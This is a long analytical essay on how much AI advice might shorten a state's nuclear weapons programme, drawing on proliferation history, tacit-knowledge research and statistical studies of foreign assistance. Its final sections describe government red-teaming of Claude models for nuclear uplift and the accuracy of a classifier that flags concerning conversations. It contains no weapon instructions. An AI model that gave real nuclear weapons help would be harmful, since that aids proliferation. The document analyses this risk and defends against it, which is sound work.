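If weaponization takes six months to two years, AI speeds up a fraction f of that time between 10 and 50 percent, and the speed-up is anywhere from twofold to infinite, the formula gives a saving of between nine days and a year. The range for f is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement. The true saving could also be zero, if the work that AI speeds up is off the critical path, or negative, if AI's errors add cycles. On these assumptions, learning f would narrow the range more than learning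 the exact speed-up, and f depends on how the state's own engineers spend their time.

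## Whether missing knowledge is what slows a programme

An AI adviser can shorten a weapons programme by supplying knowledge only if the programme lacks knowledge that a model can put into words. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how scarce the knowledge needed for a weapon is and, since large language models appeared, about how much of it a model could provide.

AI would save the most time if the missing knowledge is hard to find but possible to write down. It would help little at either extreme of the older argument. If a competent state can find everything it needs in a library, AI mostly saves it some reading, and if people can learn the work only by doing it, advice cannot replace the practice.

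### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret experiment. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. After France became the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, American analysts had begun to call whichever country came next the "Nth country", and the experiment was named after this term.

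Livermore picked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took three, ending in April 1967 after about three person-years of labour. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions wouldn't give them accidental hints.

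Officials called the experiment a success. In a notice, the State Department credited the three physicists, who worked part-time, with "a workable nuclear weapons design". James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the summary report, told government audiences the same. But censors removed the technical conclusions before the report was released, so outsiders cannot check whether the officials were right.

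The historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that the Nth Country team's design would have yielded a few kilotons at most. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein 2012) points out that, in the fragments that survive, Livermore's own reviewers disagreed with some of the team's figures and thought its confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the team to expect an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima", but Wellerstein finds the phrase too vague to settle the question.

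The team built and tested nothing, so even a sound design would have left most of the job undone. The report assumed that the state would already have a weapons factory, a reactor and processing plants. It estimated that the plants for producing the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The physicists had been ignorant of weapons, but they were unusually good at physics. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

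Three person-years is very little labour for a government. Faster design work would not have helped a state still waiting for its material. A state that already had the material could have saved much of the same time by assigning more than two or three junior physicists.

### Kemp on enrichment

States may not lack the knowledge to make fissile material, either. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), MIT nuclear engineering professor R. Scott Kemp argued that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, without foreign assistance or controlled imports. Kemp, who had advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, examined the history of centrifuge programmes around the world and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries for the study.

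Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp looked at 21 programmes and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Both proportions are about two thirds, but Jenkins counted only states that succeeded in building a facility, so his figure is little help in estimating the chance of failure.

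Kemp argues that basic centrifuge technology stood still while ordinary industry improved. Making a basic centrifuge took advanced engineering in the 1960s, but by the 1970s and 1980s many countries had the tools to do it. Managing the work was still hard, as Kemp explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*: "States must know how to run a research and development program." Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own institutions. This is close to Hymans's argument that bad management slowed the later programmes.

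Kemp's case is more about whether states can enrich uranium than how soon they can do it. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites Kemp's estimate that home-grown programmes took an average of two years to complete a simple centrifuge design. In the study that Sagan cites, centrifuge programmes took an average of 14 years to reach significant production. The samples differ, but much of the gap must come from the work after the design is complete, such as building a plant and getting thousands of machines to run reliably.

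If Kemp is right, an AI model would teach most states little about the basic machine, though it might still help them find faults. Jenkins notes that export controls slow states down by forcing them to develop and troubleshoot the technology themselves, and good advice could shorten the delay. Such advice could do less for a government that cannot run a research programme.

### Skill that nobody has written down

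The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that published knowledge is not enough to build a bomb. Their article (adapted as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Carrigan 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). Someone who lacks tacit knowledge has to learn it from a person who has it or work it out again by trial and error.

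MacKenzie and Spinardi's earliest evidence comes from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the fissile material was available. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that some of what Los Alamos lacked may have been textbook knowledge from other fields. An AI model could easily supply that kind of knowledge today.

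They also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. By the 1980s the designers had the fastest computers in the world and simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet they insisted the programs were only approximations. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield was within 25 percent of it. Knowing when to trust the computer took judgement, which juniors learned by working beside senior designers. The interviewees estimated that a newcomer with relevant training needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully, and that the country had only about fifty good designers. One had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

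These witnesses had reasons to stress how hard their work was, since weapons scientists were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and some feared for their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have preferred to credit the software. A bigger problem with their testimony is that most of the designers had worked only on advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than crude ones. Ten years of training cannot be a minimum for a first device, since the United States built one in three years without anyone who had done it before.

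MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that later programmes took longer than the American one, although their scientists had more to read. The Soviet team even had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and set out to copy it. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for 70 people, and eventually needed many times that number. Britain could call on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 it planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people outside its factories, more than 1,000 of them on the weapon.

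The time these programmes took is weak evidence that missing knowledge slowed them, because each state also had to make its own fissile material, which probably determined when it got a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long the design work alone would have taken, conceding that nobody can tell. The staffing figures are better evidence. A thousand people were working on the British weapon even though their leaders knew what it should look like when finished.

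Livermore is the case that comes closest to avoiding this problem, since it could draw on American stocks of material. When it opened in September 1952 as the country's second weapons laboratory, its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. But it had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so inexperience only partly explains the failures. A more cautious newcomer might have done better. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every other country's first test up to 1995 had worked, though North Korea's first test, in 2006, mostly failed.

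MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that three of the four states that followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb took less than the seven years the Americans had needed. By then each of the four had an experienced organisation, which fits the view that tacit knowledge matters most for the first weapon.

### What missing skill costs

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 essay by Michael Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but rarely stops it. Dennis, who wrote as a private citizen without access to secret material, called this lack a "show slower". He expected a programme without such knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The essay relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for its history, so it adds little independent evidence,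 but it puts their argument in terms of time, which they avoid doing in their own article.

Public accounts seldom record how long a particular gap in skill delayed a programme. Carrigan gives an example from Iran, whose engineers had the materials and instructions for their centrifuges but kept losing machines because of a small mistake in assembly. Finding the cause by trial and error probably took them weeks, and an experienced builder could have warned them on the first day. A programme may run into dozens of such problems. The delays can add up to years if each problem holds up all other work, but the total is much shorter if teams work on many of them at once.

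Tacit knowledge can also become explicit or be built into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that much of what the early weapons programmes had to build or calculate is now for sale. In their newspaper summary of the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that Iraq bought key equipment but still needed time to learn how to use it. They also say that nothing in their findings rules out a crude device made "reasonably quickly" by people willing to take short cuts, as South Africa did to some extent.

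### The dispute over AI

Some researchers think that language models can already do much of what experienced colleagues do. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a report for the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They examine the case of a Norwegian extremist who made an explosive by difficult chemistry, along with earlier attempts to write out laboratory work on viruses step by step. From these cases they list the elements of success in a technical project that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding procedure with a virus and judged their guidance accurate.

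Brent and McKelvey's evidence covers only guidance, and accurate instructions can still fail in the hands of someone who has never done the work. But current models are far more capable than the three they used. Unlike a manual, a model can also prompt a user to describe what went wrong and suggest what to try next, which is a large part of what a beginner gets from a mentor. Revill and Jefferson (2023), who also study biological weapons, agree that the barrier is lower than it was. They find that information and communications technology has partly eroded it, though only for some aspects of tacit knowledge.

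Allison and Herzog write that in the worst case, advanced models may rival entire nuclear weapon design teams within a few years, "especially in compressing tacit knowledge". Montgomery expects the net effect of AI and other new technologies on proliferation to be small. He argues that a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes anything. A state has to obtain it, put it to use and fit it into the rest of its programme, and other states then react. A lack of tacit knowledge, a weak industrial base or an organisation that cannot absorb new methods can delay the second stage.

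Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's cases are about hardware. They say general-purpose AI is already so widespread that most states have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine had drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison fits their argument poorly. The hobbyists had learned to fly drones by flying them, so their example shows that civilian practice can transfer to military work. It doesn't show whether practice in using AI can stand in for practice in building things, which is the point in dispute.

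Montgomery's argument also has a gap, because he hardly considers an AI model that answers an engineer's questions. He writes about AI mostly as a way to detect proliferation. His main case is the centrifuge technology that the A. Q. Khan network sold, which arrived as incomplete plans and second-hand parts with nobody to explain them. An AI adviser might have explained them. His conclusion that AI's effect will be small is therefore an extrapolation from other technologies, just as Allison and Herzog's is a forecast from the pace of AI progress.

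Part of the disagreement arises because people use "tacit knowledge" to mean several things. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition includes both knowledge that nobody has written down and knowledge that nobody could write down. An AI model is much more likely to supply the first kind than the second.

| What is missing | Example | What a model could probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | The literature that the Livermore physicists read | Most of it, but a capable state can find it anyway |
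| Practical knowledge that nobody wrote down | The cause of Iran's assembly failures | A good deal, if it can work out the cause from a description |
| Skill of hand and eye | The PCR technicians' "golden hands" | Coaching, though the person still has to practise |
| Judgement shared across an organisation | Senior designers reviewing juniors' work | Another opinion, which someone has to know when to trust |

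The second row probably accounts for most of the time that AI could save. Livermore is a reason not to expect too much from the first, because its staff failed twice despite having a complete set of secret documents, far more than any public model could have learned from. A model would have to work out by reasoning the answers that the staff did not find in those files. Models are improving quickly at that kind of reasoning, so the designer's inability to write a textbook of the craft in the 1980s is only moderate evidence about what a machine can put into words now.

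### From the laboratory bench to a weapons programme

Brent and McKelvey's argument should carry over to individual learning. A technician in a weapons programme has to learn to use unfamiliar equipment and find out why a part has failed, and a patient adviser helps with that in any field. Programmes may also get more from good advice than amateurs would, because they have the workshops and trained staff to act on it.

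Other parts of the argument apply poorly to a nuclear programme, where no single person's ignorance is the obstacle. In the Norwegian case one person had to know enough, so each answer that person obtained removed an obstacle to the whole plan. More than 1,000 people worked on the British weapon, and many of their difficulties arose between specialities, when a change to one group's part upset another's. American designers described their judgement as collective and said that no design went into production until their colleagues had reviewed it intensively. A model can explain a procedure to everyone in a programme, but that does not ensure that they will agree on a design or admit mistakes to their superiors.

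A weapons programme also gets feedback more slowly than someone working at a laboratory bench. The bench worker can often follow a model's suggestion, see the result within days and ask again, whereas the programme has to make large or precise parts first and may never test the complete device.

Brent and McKelvey are also worried about motivated people with little training, whereas a state can hire physicists and engineers and send them abroad to learn. Carrigan found that almost every successful nuclear state placed scientists in foreign laboratories in its early years and then brought them home. This suggests that governments did not expect reading to be enough, though some of the scientists may have gone to use equipment that their own countries lacked. A state that already has such people starts with much more expertise than an amateur, so the same model adds less.

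The biological evidence therefore suggests that AI could shorten the time individuals in a state nuclear programme spend learning and finding faults, especially in a state with workshops and material but few experienced engineers. The evidence gives no reason to think that AI could make up for a missing factory or a badly run organisation.

### An observation that would separate the two views

A civilian engineering project could show how much practical skill a model can convey. Dennis describes an unintended test of this kind, with published papers instead of a model. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build a working one until they had hired one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to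 be sure of success.

Researchers could repeat this on purpose, with a harmless machine that few people know how to build. They would give three groups of teams the published literature, and would also give the second group a leading AI model and the third a person who had built the machine before. They would record how long each team took and how many failed attempts it made. If models can put skill into words, the teams with AI should finish almost as soon as those with the experienced builder. If the sceptics are right, the teams with AI should finish their plans sooner than those with only the literature, but fail about as often once they start building.

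The project would have to be large enough to need dozens of people from several trades, and slow enough that a failed attempt set the work back by weeks. Success on a small bench experiment would support Brent and McKelvey's argument about individuals, but would not show whether AI helps a large organisation as much. A trial of the larger kind would be expensive, but it would measure how many months AI saves on physical work, which dialogues with a model cannot do.

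## What foreign help did to earlier timelines

Foreign help is the closest historical comparison to help from AI. Spies, allied governments and smugglers have passed nuclear knowledge to states that wanted a bomb, and some also supplied equipment and material. The Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Libya each received a different kind of help. Only the Soviet case has a reasonably firm estimate of the time saved.

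### Soviet espionage

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed on papers about the bomb and the plants that made its fissile material. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. It tested one in August 1949, so by his estimate the spies saved it roughly two to three years. Other common estimates are one to two years.

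The second Soviet test supports an estimate that foreign help saved the Soviet Union about two years. The first bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American one, but Soviet scientists were also working on their own design, which they tested in September 1951. Without the copy, they might have finished their own design sooner, because they could have given it their full attention, or later, because they would have learned less.

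The Soviet Union received the papers without equipment or advisers, so this case is the most like advice from an AI model. But the country had excellent physicists and spent heavily on the programme, and its scientists still had to check the intelligence in case it was mistaken or planted. The Soviet Union also seems to have been waiting for its fissile material until shortly before the test. If so, information about only the bomb would have saved little time, and much of the saving must have come from the papers on reactors and plants.

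### Soviet aid to China

China received equipment and advisers as well as information. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), the Soviet Union provided key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1960, and trained Chinese technicians. Moscow charged little or nothing, partly because it feared an American attack on China. It had also promised a sample bomb, but broke that promise in 1959 and recalled its advisers in 1960.

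After the Soviet advisers left, China gave the plutonium plants lower priority than the enrichment plant, which it finished alone. It tested a uranium device in October 1964 but did not test a device containing plutonium until 1968. The advisers' withdrawal therefore probably delayed China's plutonium work more than its first bomb.

The time that Soviet help saved is harder to estimate. About six years passed between the first deliveries and China's first highly enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, cites an average of 4.8 years for the six countries, including China, that succeeded with the same enrichment method. China was not unusually quick, but it was much poorer than most of the others and could hardly have made the missing parts as fast. The help probably saved it several years, but this is hard to confirm because no comparable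 country tried the same thing without help.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan had two main sources of help, which may have affected its timeline in opposite directions. The first was the set of centrifuge plans that A. Q. Khan stole in the 1970s from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Montgomery argues that the theft slowed Pakistan down. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine, and switching to Khan's meant changing the rest of its enrichment plans. Kemp estimates that the design took six years to complete, and that simple home-grown machines took two years on average.

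Those figures imply that the programme lost four years, but only in the design stage. The figures are also for different machines, and a Pakistani team working alone might have been slower than average. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* reached a milder conclusion than Montgomery's, based on its earlier simulation: Khan may have done little to shorten the programme.

Pakistan's other source of help was China, which, according to Kroenig, gave it highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. This help very likely saved time, since it included some of the material Pakistan was waiting for, but Kroenig does not estimate how much time. Overall, foreign help could have either sped up or delayed Pakistan's program.

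Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea made the best use of it, choosing a better design than the other two and learning to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that the network did not materially speed up that test. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Kroenig cites a 2007 American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons by 2009, and credits Pakistani help for much of that progress. Iran still has no nuclear weapons, though this reflects its leaders' choices as well as its engineering.

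### Libya

Libya bought nearly everything the Khan network offered, including a weapon design, but never came close to building a bomb. Khan complained that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

The purchases also exposed Libya's programme and gave other governments evidence to use against it. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and had the ship intercepted. Libya gave up its programme that year, so any time the help had saved did not lead to a weapon.

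Libya may not have been trying very hard to build a bomb. Montgomery suggests that its leaders wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. This weakens the case as evidence about the value of foreign help, because a state that does not much want a bomb will waste even good help.

### What the statistics show

Kroenig tested whether foreign help makes a state more likely to get nuclear weapons. He counted only "sensitive" assistance from another state, which he defined as help designing or building weapons, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material. He excluded training, research reactors and power reactors. Twelve states received sensitive assistance by this definition.

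His data cover 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. He used a Cox model, which estimates the hazard, roughly the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard without assistance, x is 1 if the state has ever received assistance and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of assistance. Kroenig also controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. He estimated β at 2.093, which means assistance multiplied the hazard by exp(2.093), or about 8.1, an increase of 711 percent. Among the 18 states that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 percent.

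The second figure is more relevant to timelines because it leaves out states that were not trying to build nuclear weapons. If a programme had a constant 5 percent chance of succeeding each year, it would take 20 years on average. Raising that chance by 338 percent, to about 22 percent, would cut the average to under five years. But the chance is not constant in real programmes, and the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 17 times the original chance.

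Only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period Kroenig studied, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Removing any one of the three did not change his result. He also compared assisted states with similar unassisted ones, which raised the estimated effect to more than 1,200 percent. That comparison cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as how badly a state wanted the bomb or how well it ran its programme. A supplier may also choose to help a state it expects to succeed.

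The classification is also uncertain in borderline cases. Kroenig describes Egypt as a state that failed to get substantial foreign help and still has no bomb, but it is also one of the twelve recipients because France helped it with reprocessing.

Fuhrmann asked whether ordinary civilian cooperation has a similar effect. His dissertation uses agreements between pairs of states to share nuclear technology, material or knowledge for peaceful purposes. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) draws on more than 2,000 such agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000. In the dissertation's Cox models, each extra agreement raises a state's hazard of starting a weapons programme by 11 percent and of acquiring weapons by 12 percent. The 2009 article adds that the effect is strongest for states that face security threats.

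Fuhrmann argues that civilian work trains people and builds organisations that a weapons programme can later use. North Korea is one of his examples. The Soviet Union began training North Korean nuclear scientists in the late 1950s and finished a research reactor there in 1965, decades before North Korea made plutonium for a bomb. Kroenig's definition excludes this help, although it probably did more for the first North Korean test than anything Khan sold.

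The size of Fuhrmann's effect is doubtful. When Fuhrmann leaves out the other variables, each agreement raises either hazard by less than 2 percent, so the larger figures depend on how the model adjusts for wealth, industry and rivalry. The larger figures also cannot hold for states with many agreements. Japan had 122, and a 12 percent rise for each would multiply its hazard by about a million. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) disputes the wider claim that civilian programmes and weapons are linked, and *Supply to Deny* argues that such studies overlook how nuclear supply has supported nonproliferation.

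### Why the studies disagree

In his 2013 chapter *Stop Helping Me*, Montgomery concluded that foreign help has often slowed weapons programmes, which is nearly the opposite of Kroenig's conclusion. In his 2025 essay, he restates the reason, which is that states that look for help are often the least able to use it, so the net effect can be small or even negative.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the three researchers counted different things as help and measured different outcomes.

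| Researcher | What counts as help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants, supplied by a state | Whether and when a state acquires nuclear weapons |
| Fuhrmann | Civilian nuclear agreements of all kinds | Whether and when a state starts a programme, and acquires weapons |
| Montgomery | Sensitive technology from any source, including theft and smuggling | How well and how fast programmes use it |

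Pakistan counts as a success for assistance in Kroenig's data because it received help from France and China and then acquired a bomb. Montgomery, however, finds that the stolen plans delayed part of the same programme. Both can be right, since help may raise a state's chance of ever getting a bomb while lengthening some of the stages.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the definitions. By Hymans's dates, the three states in Kroenig's data that had sensitive assistance and succeeded took 14 years on average, while the six that succeeded without it took under six years. This gap doesn't show that help slowed states down, because the six include the United States, Britain and France, which needed less of it. Kroenig tries to correct for such differences in his model, and his result depends on how well the correction works.

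Kroenig's evidence that foreign help can work is fairly convincing, especially for China and Israel, but his percentages are too uncertain to convert into months saved. Montgomery shows that help can also slow a program down, though his main evidence comes from one smuggling network that sold poor-quality goods.

### Who could use the help

Foreign help seems to have shortened programmes where the recipient could absorb it. Montgomery uses "absorb" to mean having the money, industry, skilled people and organisational maturity to use a new technology. For instance, a design that assumes easy access to precision engineering can slow down a country that has none.

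Israel is the clearest case of foreign help succeeding. France built it a reactor and a reprocessing plant, supplied a weapon design, trained its scientists and let them watch French tests. Kroenig dates Israel's first weapon to 1967. Less than a decade earlier, it had little more than a small research reactor. China had far less industry but good management, and it finished its enrichment plant after its Soviet advisers had left.

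In these cases, the effect of the recipient's ability cannot be fully separated from the effect of the help's quality, because Israel was a capable state that received complete plants and Libya was a weak one that received second-hand parts. Comparing Libya with North Korea is more useful because both bought from Khan, and North Korea got much more out of what it bought. Even so, North Korea probably did not start production at home until about twelve years after the first Pakistani help, which Kroenig dates to 1997.

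Kroenig's estimates also suggest that the recipient's industrial capacity mattered. The hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons was about 31 times as high for states above a modest threshold of steel production and electricity capacity as for similar states below it. This effect is nearly four times that of sensitive assistance, and it is estimated more precisely.

Foreign help can also weaken a recipient if the people it trains leave. Many did in Yugoslavia, which Hymans (2023) uses as a case study of civil nuclear cooperation.

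### AI compared with a foreign adviser

An AI model is like a foreign adviser in some ways and has advantages over one in others, but it cannot supply the most valuable things that past foreign helpers provided.

| | Foreign adviser | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Few people, whom their government can recall | Many copies at once; a provider can cut off a hosted model but not one that runs on the state's own computers |
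| Patience | Limited time, and often orders to hold things back | Will explain the same point any number of times, if it agrees to help |
| Breadth | Deep experience of one or two specialities | Some knowledge of nearly every field |
| Reliability | Has usually seen the method work, but may be wrong or withhold information | Can be confidently wrong, and has not done the work itself |
| Physical presence | Can watch, touch and demonstrate | Depends on what staff describe or show it |
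| Equipment | Often comes with parts, plants or material | None |

AI differs most from past help in its availability. China lost its Soviet advisers within weeks, and nobody could replace them. A state running a capable model on its own computers could not lose it this way. The state could also give every technician an AI adviser, whereas a foreign government might send a few dozen specialists.

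Broad knowledge is useful because many delays arise between specialities. Allison and Herzog argue that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models good across mathematics, coding and science, so nuclear-related competence will come without anyone funding it specifically. A human adviser's knowledge is narrower, but an adviser who has run a plant knows which faults matter and which can wait.

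Allison and Herzog accept that the models of 2025 often had narrow expertise, and that even the best needed human review for complex, high-stakes work. Models have improved a lot since then. Human helpers were not always reliable either. Khan, for example, supplied faulty plans. The Soviet scientists who checked their spies' reports had the skill to do so, but a state that relies on AI because it lacks experts is less able to check the answers.

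The last two rows of the table matter most for timelines. All twelve recipients in Kroenig's data had help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so his estimates cannot show what advice alone would do. They also cannot show how much more Chinese technicians helped by staying in Pakistan until the plant worked than they would have by answering questions from home.

The Soviet case is a better guide, because the spies supplied only information. It suggests that excellent information can save a strong state a year or two over a whole programme. AI might save more, because scientists can ask it questions, which they could not do with stolen papers. The saving would probably be smaller for a state that already has its fissile material, because less time is left to save and part of the Soviet saving came from making the material faster.

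### Whether AI spreads differently

Montgomery expects AI to meet the same obstacles as earlier technologies. Pakistan's nuclear programme, for example, was badly organised to absorb new technology, because its uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other and almost nobody supervised Khan. Nuclear programmes are also hard to redirect once they have committed to one way of making fissile material. Montgomery adds that governments responded to past breakthroughs by tightening export controls, after discovering Iraq's programme and again after exposing Khan's network. He expects them to react in the same way if AI makes the bomb much easier to build.

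Allison and Herzog reply that most states already have people able to use general-purpose AI. They add that a model can spread expertise at the price of consumer electronics, while governments have to pay for detection equipment that has no other market.

Their reply is more convincing about access to AI than about what a state would do with it. A ministry's staff can use AI every day without the ministry reorganising a weapons programme around it, and an AI adviser cannot make rival teams cooperate. But part of Montgomery's argument applies poorly to AI. Khan's customers revealed their programmes by importing recognisable parts, whereas running a model on a state's own computers involves no such shipments. Export controls also work less well on a file that anyone can copy, and Montgomery accepts that digital technologies are harder to contain.

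AI could also make a state better able to absorb other help, which earlier suppliers did only when they sent people or took in trainees. A good model could help engineers find the gaps in plans like Khan's and train the staff to carry them out. But Libya also had a weak industrial base and leaders who may not have wanted a bomb very much, and an AI adviser would not have changed either.

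## What is known about AI help with nuclear weapons work

The US government has tested whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it keeps the results secret. The public evidence is indirect. It consists mainly of the accuracy of a filter that spots worrying conversations, expert discussions about nuclear theft, tests of AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and a test vehicle that American weapons laboratories designed with AI. Some of this evidence shows time savings, but none for a state building its first weapon.

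### The secret tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic says that information about nuclear weapons is too sensitive for a private company to judge the risk alone. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the company put one of the most advanced models of the time into a top-secret computing environment, where NNSA staff tested it systematically. She said they have since tested later models in their own secure cloud and sent Anthropic feedback. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reproduces her remarks.

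The method was red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help out of a model. Anthropic's account gives no results. It also doesn't specify whether the testers had a terrorist group or a state in mind, whether they compared the model with people working without it, or whether they timed anything, so even the full results might not include an estimate of how many months AI could save.

American law is one reason for the secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be secret even if its author never saw a classified document. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A model's answers could presumably fall under the same rule. Publishing detailed scores would also reveal information,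 because it would show everyone which answers government experts had marked as correct.

Anthropic had its own reason for secrecy, since it could not share its users' conversations with a government agency. These two limits shaped the only part of the work with published figures.

### What the classifier's figures measure

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described its purpose as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. The NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of warning signs that it could share with the company, which Anthropic used to build the classifier.

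To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic generated artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right.

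The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and had an overall error rate of 3.8 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning (0.038 / 0.052). With 300 prompts, that would mean roughly 219 concerning prompts, 11 of them missed, and 81 harmless ones. Raising no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent.

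Far fewer than 73 percent of real conversations are concerning. If one in every 1,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were a genuine attempt at misuse, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, then out of 100,000 conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic found false alarms after it began using the classifier on a share of its traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running.

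None of this measures uplift, which depends on what a user can do after the conversation. The classifier's accuracy shows how well it recognises what a conversation is about, and it can be high or low regardless of how much the model would help a weapons team. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give similar people the same job with and without the model, and compare how long they took and how often they failed.

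NNSA experts thought the risk justified spending a year on testing and helping to build a monitoring classifier, which Anthropic has deployed as an experiment. This is weak evidence of danger, because a careful agency might do the same for a risk it considered small but growing.

### The doubts of Khlaaf and Gault

In the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the classifier would work. One critic, Heidy Khlaaf, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and has a background in nuclear safety. Anthropic had promised that Claude would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon, which Khlaaf dismissed as a magic trick and security theatre. Khlaaf argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

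In the text that Briefly reproduces, the article also raises a different doubt, calling the building of nuclear weapons "both a precise science and a solved problem". Much about the most advanced American weapons is secret, but the original science is 80 years old.

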